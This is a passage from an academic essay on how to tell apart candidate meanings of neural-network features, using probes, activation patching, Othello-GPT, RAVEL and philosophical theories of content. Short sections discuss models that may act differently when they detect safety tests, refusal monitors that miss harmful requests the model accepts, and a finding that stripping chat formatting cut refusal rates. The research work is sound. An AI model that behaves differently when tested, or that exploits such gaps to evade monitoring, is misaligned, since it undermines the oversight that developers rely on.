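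These improvements may still miss the inputs that matter most for the disjunction problem. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), *FADE* computes two of its scores by having a language model rate how well each passage matches the label as 0, 1 or 2, then discarding the passages rated 1. If the label is "cat", a passage about a fox might well get a 1. Discarding it makes the score cleaner but removes the evidence that would separate "cat" from "cat or fox".

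Researchers can also look for a feature's misses without using labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They tested latents from an SAE with about a million, excluding those that were too rare or that didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. People then compared a sample of the passages that hadn't activated a latent with its original examples. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, versus 83% of passages that had activated the latent, so poor imitation doesn't seem to explain most of the misses.

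Most well-scored latents therefore passed, but for 6% the label suggested by the examples was probably too broad, or the latent was unreliable. We can't tell which without knowing what the latent represents. A latent that fires on only some passages about watermelons might represent watermelons but fail to fire on many passages about them, or it might represent something narrower that people don't notice.

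The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the body of text, the random sample of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

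An ICC near 1 means that features keep roughly the same scores relative to one another each time they are scored. When only the sample of passages changed, the ICC for simulation scores was about zero in both models tested. Average scores hid this problem because they stayed fairly stable while the scores of individual features rose and fell. Rewording a label had much less effect on most scores. A difference of 0.05 between "cat" and "cat or fox" may therefore reflect the sample of passages more than the feature.

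### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

A larger random sample would reduce the noise, but it is an inefficient way to choose between two particular contents. If one picture in 10,000 shows a fox, we would need 100,000 random pictures to get about ten foxes, so it is better to search for pictures of foxes. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose response to the bridge could equally suggest "bridge" or "famous landmark". We need to test the feature on other bridges and other landmarks to distinguish those alternatives.

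Researchers have done this most thoroughly for *truth*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 language models. There were several rival contents to exclude. The direction might represent how likely the wording is, or whether the names in the statement often go together. A few examples show which statements help:

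| Statement | True | Likely wording | Names go together | Commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | yes | yes | by many people |

A direction that sorts the first two statements correctly could have any of the four contents. The word "not" separates truth from likely wording, because a language model still gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest model gave its text was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 for the negated versions.

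Earlier probes had failed this kind of test. As Marks and Tegmark recount, Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that probes built by Azaria and Mitchell didn't generalise to statements containing "not". The probes may have detected something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

Marks and Tegmark got better results, especially with larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated in the same direction. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. By contrast, probes trained to detect likely wording did worse than chance on some collections in which likely statements tended to be false. These results are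 good evidence that larger models have a direction for something more general than likely wording or associated names.

It doesn't show that the direction represents truth rather than what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark say so, since they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. We could also test common misconceptions, such as the one about Sydney, but a high score for that statement would have two possible explanations. The direction may represent what people commonly believe, or it may represent truth in a model that is wrong about Australia. To choose between them, we need misconceptions that the model rejects in other tests, such as when it answers questions about Australia.

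Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come close to this. They had language models play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false statements the figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The direction separating the two was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, so "true" and "what Darwin would accept" can be separated.

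Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures. The model readily spoke in character, but the average score of falsehoods that the figures believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. The topic or wording probably explains most of that 0.43, rather than past belief, because false statements that the figures would have rejected had similar scores. Few people believe in the aether today, so this experiment doesn't exclude present-day common belief as the content. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

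Truth has other close rivals. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes agreement with the real world from agreement with the context, which may be fictional. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" agrees with the stories but not with the real world, so testing a direction on such statements could show which kind of agreement it tracks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements that count as neither true nor false for the model, because what it has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. A probe trained only on true and false statements has no separate output for a claim about an invented town, so a low score could mean "false" or just "not supported". The paper tests all three kinds of statement and concludes that common linear classifiers don't capture reliable directions for truth.

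### Harmful, or about to be refused?

A chat model usually refuses requests for bomb-making instructions. A feature that fires on such requests might represent that the request is harmful or that the model is going to refuse it. Ordinary examples can't separate these candidates, because most harmful requests lead to refusals and most harmless ones don't. Harmful requests that the model accepts can help separate them, as can harmless requests that it refuses, perhaps because they contain an alarming word.

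*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful. Activations at the fixed formatting that follows each request in a chat model's input cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings sometimes differ. Removing the formatting also made refusals less common. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to about 59%.

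Testing with the right inputs succeeded here, because it replaced one ambiguous label with two better ones. A monitor that tracked only refusal would miss the harmful requests that the model accepts, which are the ones that matter most. But the first grouping might instead represent "what the trainers considered harmful", because the people who trained the model decided which requests it should refuse. Testing this would require requests that the trainers misjudged.

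### Being tested, or something that looks like a test?

Developers have a similar problem when they suspect that a model behaves differently in safety tests. If a feature fires during tests and not during ordinary use, they might label it "being tested", but it could instead represent the style of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a multiple-choice question. A teacher's request for help writing an exam can have that style during ordinary use, and a developer can test the model without it by replaying a real customer's conversation.

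If the feature fires for the teacher but not for the replayed conversation, that shows it depends on how the input looks. But this would be true whatever the feature represented, because if a customer and a tester send exactly the same text under the same conditions, every feature will have the same activations in both cases. A feature that represents "being tested" would then be right in one case and wrong in the other, just as a feature that represents "cat" can be wrong about a convincing replica of a cat.

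Such inputs can still rule out cruder contents. If the feature fires on every multiple-choice question, including those in requests from teachers, "multiple-choice question" is a better label than "being tested". If it responds to many different signs of a test and stops firing when the text makes clear that a teacher is asking, "being tested" becomes more plausible. A developer who only wants to know whether test results will carry over to ordinary use may care more about the feature's dependence on style than about its exact content.

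### Can a model tell us what its feature means?

Some researchers skip the examples and have the model put an internal state into words. In one method that Paulo and colleagues describe, researchers give the model a question about the meaning of a placeholder word and insert the feature's activity at the placeholder's position. The model then continues the text with something related to the feature, which may reveal possibilities that nobody had thought to test.

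We still have to interpret the words the model produces. If it writes "cat", the inserted state might represent cats, the topic of cats or the word "cat", since any of these could make that word likely. Asking the model whether its answer also covers foxes doesn't help much, because once it has written "cat", it can answer from what it knows about that word without using the feature. The question also assumes that the placeholder means something, so the model may produce a meaning for any state. As with BERT, a sensible control would be to insert random directions and see whether the answers sound just as convincing.

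We also can't assume that a model's words match its internal states. When the fine-tuned Llama model in Sturgeon and colleagues' study stated a historical figure's false belief and was then challenged, it stood by the belief only 14% of the time. Its truth scores had also barely changed. A model's answer about a feature might similarly reflect what usually follows that kind of question.

Even a sincere human answer would need clarifying. Huang and colleagues point out that the label "years between 2000 and 2003" is unclear about whether 2000 and 2003 are included, and remark that explanations "often need their own explanations". We can settle that case by testing the two years, so a verbal answer is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test on further inputs.

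### What finitely many tests leave open

Testing never covers everything a label could apply to. Huang and colleagues treat a label's meaning as an infinite set of strings, and any experiment can include only a few of them. There are about $10^{150}$ possible passages of just 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. For any 20 untested passages, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, candidate contents that agree on every other passage and differ only in which of those 20 they include.

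Most of these candidates are absurd, such as "cat, except in these three sentences". We can reasonably ignore them unless something about the network suggests otherwise, since a simpler content usually predicts new results better. But absorption produces similar exceptions, as with the latent for words starting with S that didn't fire on "short". Nobody would have guessed that exception from the latent's strongest activations. So simplicity is a better reason to try one candidate before another than to stop testing.

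Even if we listed every fox that activates the cat feature, we wouldn't know whether the rest of the network then treats those foxes as cats. We need to know this, among other things, to say whether the feature misrepresents them.

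## Can changing a feature and watching the output separate the candidates?

Researchers can find out how a network treats a fox that activates its cat feature by changing the feature's value and observing the output. The feature could correlate with foxes even if no later layer used it. But if the output changes when researchers intervene on the value and keep the input fixed, something later in the network depends on that value.

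### Turning a feature up

The simplest intervention is *steering*, or setting a feature's value directly. In an example Beckmann and Queloz describe, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet then claimed to be the bridge instead of saying it had none. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps cause what the model writes and doesn't just correlate with the bridge.

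That seems right, but several candidate contents predict much the same result. The model could write about the bridge whether the feature represents the bridge, the topic of the bridge, or that the next words are likely to be *Golden Gate Bridge*. Ten times the normal maximum also never occurs in ordinary use, and a direction may not keep its usual interpretation at such values. Steering is therefore better at showing that a feature affects the output than at showing what it represents.

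### Copying a value from another input

*Activation patching* uses values that the feature actually takes. Researchers record the feature's value on one input, then substitute it for the feature's value while the network processes a second input.

Suppose that two networks each have a feature with a value of 5 for cats and 3 for foxes. In network A, a later component answers "cat" for values above 4 and "fox" for values between 2 and 4. In network B, a later component answers "nest raider" for anything above 2. We can now copy the fox's value into the run on the cat:

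| | Cat picture, own value of 5 | Cat picture, fox's value of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | "cat" | "fox" |
| Network B | "nest raider" | "nest raider" |

The two features fire on the same inputs, so testing more inputs would not reveal this difference. "Cat or fox" fits network B well, but in network A it leaves out a distinction that later processing depends on.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, treat "interchange intervention" as another name for the same operation. Researchers often use the term when they are testing a hypothesis about a network's intermediate steps. They write the hypothesis down as an algorithm, make the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we want to know what one of its internal states holds. We record the state for 4 + 7 + 5 and copy it into the run on 1 + 2 + 3:

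| What the state holds | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The second number | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| The third number | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |
| The sum of the first two | 11 + 3 = 14 |

The state may correlate with all four quantities, but an output of 14 would support only the last of these hypotheses.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The best case for interventions comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white stones on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's stones between two of the player's own. The trapped stones then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E6", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was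 illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A model trained without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained non-linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported that one stone had changed colour. If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the model's top eight predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked just as well on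 boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

We have already met the finding of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that linear probes read "mine" and "yours" (relative to the player whose turn it is) far better than black and white. A little arithmetic shows why non-linear probes could still read the colours. Let $m$ be 1 for my stone and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of a stone, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

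$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't do this multiplication, but a non-linear probe can. The activations contained the information about colour in a form that takes an extra step to extract.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account with a much simpler intervention. They added the "mine" direction to the activations to turn an opponent's stone into the player's own, and the "empty" direction to remove a stone. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they changed a stone and 0.02 when they removed one, compared with about 2.7 with no intervention.

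On Black's turn, making a stone mine and making it black are the same change, so a single successful intervention doesn't show that the direction represents "mine" rather than "black". But the same direction works on both players' turns, which favours "mine". If we called it "black", it would have to mean black on one turn and white on the next. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and some of the model's heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which also favours "mine".

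### Which rivals survive on the Othello board?

These experiments show that the board directions are not just correlates that the model doesn't use. They also count against the idea that each direction only represents that certain next moves are legal. Changing one stone makes different moves legal depending on the stones around it, and the model's predictions followed those rules even on impossible boards.

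A subtler rival to "there is a stone of mine on E6" is a property of the list of moves: "under the rules, the moves so far leave a stone of mine on E6". In any legal game, both are true or both are false. The impossible boards don't separate them either. The researchers changed the activations but not the moves, so both contents were false of the actual game, and both explain the moves the model then predicted. A computer generated the games in Li and colleagues' larger dataset by choosing legal moves at random, so there were no physical stones for the model to represent. For such a game, we might reasonably think that the position is nothing more than the result of applying the rules to the moves, and that these aren't really two contents.

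The board also doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model has several circuits for the task, including simpler ones for when few squares are empty. Changing the board directions still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The model therefore still uses the board at that stage, but an intervention that shows a network uses a feature doesn't necessarily show that the network needs it.

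In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show which candidate content is correct, because all seven models could share that content whichever it is.

### A city's country without its language

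In Othello, researchers know exactly how changing one stone should affect the legal moves. The RAVEL benchmark attempts something similar for ordinary language models, using facts about cities, verbs, occupations and other subjects. It contains 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose we think that a set of directions carries a city's continent. We take its value from "Tokyo is a large city" and copy it into the run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the model answers "Asia", the directions affect the continent. We then make the same swap for "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", they carry the continent without the language. Huang and colleagues score how often the intended attribute changes (Cause) and how often the others stay the same (Iso), and average the two:

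$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

They tested several ways of finding such directions in the model Llama2-7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that swapping their values changes the intended attribute, and a multi-task version also trains them to leave the other attributes alone. Four of the results, as percentages, were:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
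|---|---|---|
| Swapping all the activations at that point | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

With ordinary DAS, changing any attribute of a city tended to change its continent and time zone too. The multi-task version did this much less, so a set of directions can carry a city's country largely without its continent. Language could also be separated from continent, but no supervised method separated country from language, or latitude from longitude.

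These directions may represent only the country, rather than "country and language" together. The model may derive the language from the country in a later layer, much as it may derive a country's capital. If so, changing Paris's country to Japan will also change the model's answer about language to "Japanese", and RAVEL would count this as a failure to isolate the country. To check, researchers could make the swap while holding fixed the later states that carry the language. This explanation works less well for latitude and longitude, since neither can be derived from the other.

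### A patch that works for the wrong reason

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described how patching along a direction can have the expected effect even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. For example, a network might receive a number $x$ and return it using three neurons with activations $(x, 0, x)$, where the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron carries the number but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

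Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction midway between the first two neurons, copying its value from a run on 10 into a run on 4. This adds 3 to each of those neurons:

$$(4, 0, 4) \;\rightarrow\; (7, 3, 4), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 3 + 4 = 10.$$

The network now gives the answer for 10, just as it would if this direction normally carried the number to the output. But the patch worked by using the first neuron's information to switch on the second, which never happens in ordinary use. In this case the problem is easy to detect, because patching either neuron separately would have no effect.

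Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out some good explanations. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Their reply is a reason not to dismiss every patching result that involves an unused or normally inactive component. But the three-neuron example is still a problem for inferring a direction's ordinary role from the effect of a patch alone.

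### Several explanations of one small network

Even when a network uses the component, more than one account of what the component does may fit the evidence. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of small networks that compute simple logical functions. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network.

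A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see how this happens. It receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. Its neurons compute

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is positive. The second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1. The first might represent *how many* inputs are 1, or just that *at least one* is. We can test these interpretations by swapping values between runs, which gives six possible combinations:

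| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Network's answer | "How many" predicts | "At least one" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | no | no | no |

The "how many" interpretation predicts "yes" when the count is more than twice $h_2$, and the "at least one" interpretation predicts "yes" when at least one input is 1 and $h_2$ is 0. We have now tried every swap, and both interpretations still pass every test.

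One response is to require an explanation to match more than the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer. That standard seems to favour "how many", since $h_1$ has different values for one input and for two. But the network's final answer never depends on that difference, which favours "at least one". We must still decide whether a feature's content should reflect every difference in its activations or only the differences that later processing uses.

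### Can any network implement any algorithm?

Researchers call an algorithm a *causal abstraction* of a network when interventions on the two have matching effects. To check for a match, they need an *alignment map*, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each step of the algorithm. They swap values in the new coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map that rotates the activation space.

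Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
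- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct answers for the task.

These assumptions are fairly realistic. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights, if we ignore rounding. Roughly, the proof works because different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs involved in a swap, look up the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

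Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this can happen in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. They tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, interventions on untrained models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of held-out examples.

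The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In another task, the same kind of flexible map reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. Still, a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence on its own.

The natural reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. In the task with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. We would expect this if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. An untrained network is a useful control, as it was for SAE labels.

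The Othello result meets these standards well. Nanda and colleagues added fixed directions to the activations instead of calculating a separate change for each board, and linear probes on an untrained network were at most 37% accurate. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes were riskier, but they also did much worse on an untrained network than on the trained one.

However, restricting the maps requires an assumption about how networks represent things, and that assumption may be wrong. If a network represents something non-linearly, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The choice can also affect which content we assign. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity, in which one neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or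 a linear representation of distance squared. The second description fits the neuron's role better because Newton's law uses the square, but someone who used a linear probe to look only for distance might conclude that the network represented distance poorly.

### A cat or something shaped like one?

Suppose we had a restricted map, a component that the network ordinarily uses, and as many interventions as we liked. We can write the network's output as

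$$y = g(v, r),$$

where $v$ is the feature's value and $r$ is everything else that later layers receive. By changing $v$ and $r$, we could in principle learn the whole of $g$. This would tell us the feature's role in the network, including which differences in its value matter and what it combines with. But $g$ works in the same way whether a value of 5 came from a cat, a stuffed cat or a researcher. To say that the 5 represents a cat, we also have to relate $v$ to things outside the network.

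Changing a feature can separate two candidate contents when they imply different effects on the output. If a feature carries a city's continent and not its language, changing it should affect the network's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language. "Cat" and "cat-shaped thing" needn't imply different effects. In a network that only names animals in photographs, both contents explain why a high value of the feature leads to the answer "cat", and why replacing it with a low value removes that answer.

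The candidates can be easier to separate when the feature affects more of what the network does. Suppose the network also answers questions, and the feature makes it more likely to say that the pictured object has a heart and was once a kitten. These conclusions follow from its being a cat but not from its shape, so they give us some reason to prefer "cat". But if another feature fires on statues and blocks those conclusions, "cat-shaped thing" may be the better label for the first feature, as it was when a later component subtracted a fox feature.

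If nothing in the network makes that distinction, we can replace "cat" with "cat-shaped thing" in every explanation of what later layers do. Cat-shaped things in photographs usually have hearts, so a network that infers a heart directly from the shape will usually be right. If it predicts that a statue has a heart, the mistake could be in the feature or in the step from shape to heart, as with the husky in snow. Changing the feature's value would have the same effects in either case.

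## Is there always a fact about which content is right?

Suppose researchers have recorded the cat feature's response to every picture, tried every intervention and studied its whole training history, and both "cat" and "cat-shaped thing" still fit the evidence. One could be right, if a theory of content gives us a good reason to prefer it. It may also be that both are right, or that the feature doesn't need a content at all. Philosophers have defended versions of each answer, mostly in debates about frogs and toads.

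### One content, fixed by function

Neander (2015), in *Why I’m not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that a toad's visual state has one correct content. A toad hunts when it sees something of roughly the right size that is long and moves in the direction of its length, as a worm does. Such things make certain cells in the toad's brain fire rapidly. Crickets, millipedes and even small mice can have the same effect, but a stunned worm that an experimenter drags sideways normally doesn't. Two candidate contents disagree about the unusual cases:

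| Candidate content | Cardboard strip moving lengthwise | Stunned cricket moving sideways, seen by a toad with brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Toad food | error | accurate |
| Worm-like thing | accurate | error |

Neander argues for the content "worm-like thing" by distinguishing explanations that depend on what the toad represents from those that don't. An ecologist can say that toads prey on crickets, and a biologist can say that crickets nourish toads, without assuming that a toad represents anything as prey or food. But explaining how the toad recognises things does depend on what its cells represent, and Neander thinks that in vision an animal must represent visible properties before invisible ones, such as being nutritious.

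The same cells also help the toad locate the thing and turn towards it. Neander replies that this makes the content more complicated but doesn't create a rival content. The state could represent "worm-like motion *there*" and be right about the motion but wrong about the place.

Shea also thinks that function and explanatory role fix content, though he accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Shea's theory gives the toad's state the content "nutritious flying object". So two theorists who appeal to function and explanation disagree about what the same cells represent.

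Bergman thinks the best explanation for such disagreements is that there is no single right answer. To test a theory of content, we need some cases where we already know the right answer, and here the theorists disagree about the answer itself. Kenneth Aizawa gives another example in the comments on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post by Gualtiero. Primates may have evolved their colour vision because it helped them find fruit, but their visual states could have done this by representing red, roundish things rather than fruit.

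Orlandi replies that our failure to say exactly what the toad's cells represent doesn't show that their content depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on the system it belongs to. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats disagreement about content as proof that it depends on our interests. But a defender of a single content needs a reason to choose between "worm-like thing" and "nutritious flying object", and the reply doesn't provide one.

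### Several contents at once

A theory of content gives the conditions a state must meet to have a given content, and a state may meet the conditions for more than one content. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) calls the set of contents whose conditions a state meets its *indeterminacy profile*. On one crude theory, a thought represents every fact that helped to cause it. Bergman's thought that his mother is tall would then represent that she is 180 cm tall and that he is visiting his parents for Christmas, because the visit prompted the thought. But even this theory rules out many contents for the thought, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon.

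Bergman's own theory is a simple version of the theories of function. Any condition that helped explain past success can be a content of the frog's state, so the state's profile includes "speck" and "insect" but not "pellet". Bergman proposes two tests for such a theory. It should be *theoretically adequate*, meaning that contents can still set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour, and specify what the state indicates. It should also be *extensionally adequate*, meaning that it accounts for the contents people actually attribute.

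It may seem that a state with no single content can't have a standard of correctness. Bergman's answer is that it has several, which form a "mosaic". If the cat feature's profile contains "cat" and "cat-shaped thing", we get:

| What makes the feature fire | Judged as "cat" | Judged as "cat-shaped thing" |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | accurate | accurate |
| A stuffed cat | error | accurate |
| A car | error | error |

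On Bergman's view, there is a fact about whether firing on the stuffed cat is a mistake, but it has two parts, because the firing is a mistake by one standard and not by the other. This still differs from a single broad content, which would make the firing simply accurate.

Someone could object that to represent something correctly is to represent it truly, and that truth doesn't come in parts. Bergman suggests that truth may belong to contents, not to the states that have them. Each content is then true or false, and a single state can have both a true content and a false one. He admits that this needs further explanation, since we ordinarily call a sentence true without specifying which of several contents we mean.

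The other two jobs are easier. The frog's tongue-shooting makes more sense if there is an insect in front of it, while its internal state is a better sign of a speck. These facts are compatible, so a profile that lists both contents tells us more than either content alone. It would be different if the profile contained both "insect" and "no insect". The profile is also extensionally adequate, because it contains the contents that rival theorists prefer, and we can treat each theorist's single label as shorthand for the part of the profile that interests them.

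One weakness is that the profile also contains "image on the frog's retina", which hardly anyone accepts as what the frog represents. Bergman leaves open whether to tolerate such contents or adopt a stricter theory. The problem is worse in a neural network, where the cat feature's profile would include patterns in every earlier layer that helped the network succeed. A researcher who accepts some indeterminacy still needs a way to limit which contents the profile includes.

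### Why this isn't vagueness

In the earlier paper, Bergman defended indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness, since words like "bald" are useful despite having no exact boundary. The later paper drops the comparison. If "tall" were indeterminate in the way the frog's state is, its profile would be a list such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm". But this list would have to start and stop somewhere, and "tall" doesn't seem to have a sharp boundary there either.

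Giving the word several profiles would not make the boundary vague. A word that meets the conditions for both {P, Q} and {Q, R} meets the conditions for P, Q and R, so it has the single profile {P, Q, R}.

Bergman prefers an account based on Millikan's work, on which we can use "tall" successfully for anyone usefully close to a clear case. "Usefully close" is vague, so it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for having any one of the precise contents. The frog's state, by contrast, clearly meets the conditions for several. For the cat feature, vagueness would be about how much of a cat a picture must show to count as a picture of one. Indeterminacy arises even when the object is clearly a stuffed cat in plain view.

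### Content as a gloss

Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that no special relation connects a brain state with what it is about. In her example, a theory of early vision might say that a mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point in an image and outputs the rate at which intensity changes. If we add that the edges of objects usually produce sharp changes, we can explain how an animal detects edges without saying that any state *represents* an edge.

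Egan calls a statement of what a state represents a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mechanism with the ability we set out to explain. On her view, the mechanism's operations and states are accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. We might choose "fly" for the frog's state to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) describes Egan's gloss as a way to market research. That understates its value, because researchers choose from among the things that the state really does correlate with.

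Neander argues that this position isn't stable, and that under pressure it turns into one of three others:

- **Dualism**, on which it is a basic and inexplicable fact that some states are about things. Egan's view makes content depend on what researchers want to explain. But wanting to explain vision, and not the flight of geese, is itself a state with a content, and the view leaves that content unexplained.
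- **Eliminativism**, on which science should stop talking about content. If glosses won't be useful in the long run, Egan's view is just a patient version of this.
- **Naturalism**, on which content is real and depends on other natural facts. If glosses will always be useful for explaining how minds work, it is hard to see why the contents aren't real.

The first part of the argument is weaker for neural networks than for minds. Neander allows that someone could treat content as a gloss in cognitive science and give a different account of what people think and want. An interpretability researcher can easily do this by saying that people's aims have real contents, while features have only the contents people give them. This reply is harder for Egan to make because, as Orlandi explains, she also treats the contents of people's beliefs as a gloss.

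Egan's best reply to the last part is a comparison with measurement. It will always be useful to say that a room is at 20°C, but that doesn't make temperature a number. Orlandi finds the comparison illuminating but thinks that we choose a temperature scale more arbitrarily than we choose which belief to attribute to someone. The choice of a feature's label is also less arbitrary, because replacing "cat" with "cat-shaped thing" changes which firings we count as mistakes, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which rooms are hotter. Egan could accept this difference and say that mistakes are also part of the gloss, but then she has to accept that no firing is a mistake apart from someone's purposes.

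As a fallback, Neander thinks that if two methods explained the toad equally well but supported different contents, we could conclude that the state really has one content relative to the first method and another relative to the second. This is very close to Bergman's position.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that content enters the research too early to be a gloss. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with what they think the brain represents, and they revise their ideas about both the vehicles and the content as they go. Egan agrees in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that researchers need some variable to look for, such as a feature of the stimulus. But they can look for a signal that varies with edges without claiming that it represents edges. Interpretability researchers who train a probe for truth start with a content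 and look for a direction that fits, while those who train an SAE get their latents first and label them afterwards, which is closer to the order Egan describes.

### Mechanism without content

Another option is to stop assigning contents to some components. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* summarises the view of radical enactivists, who hold that thinking and perceiving don't always depend on states with content. Shea reports a related objection from John Krakauer, who opposes positing representations when we don't seem to need them to explain behaviour.

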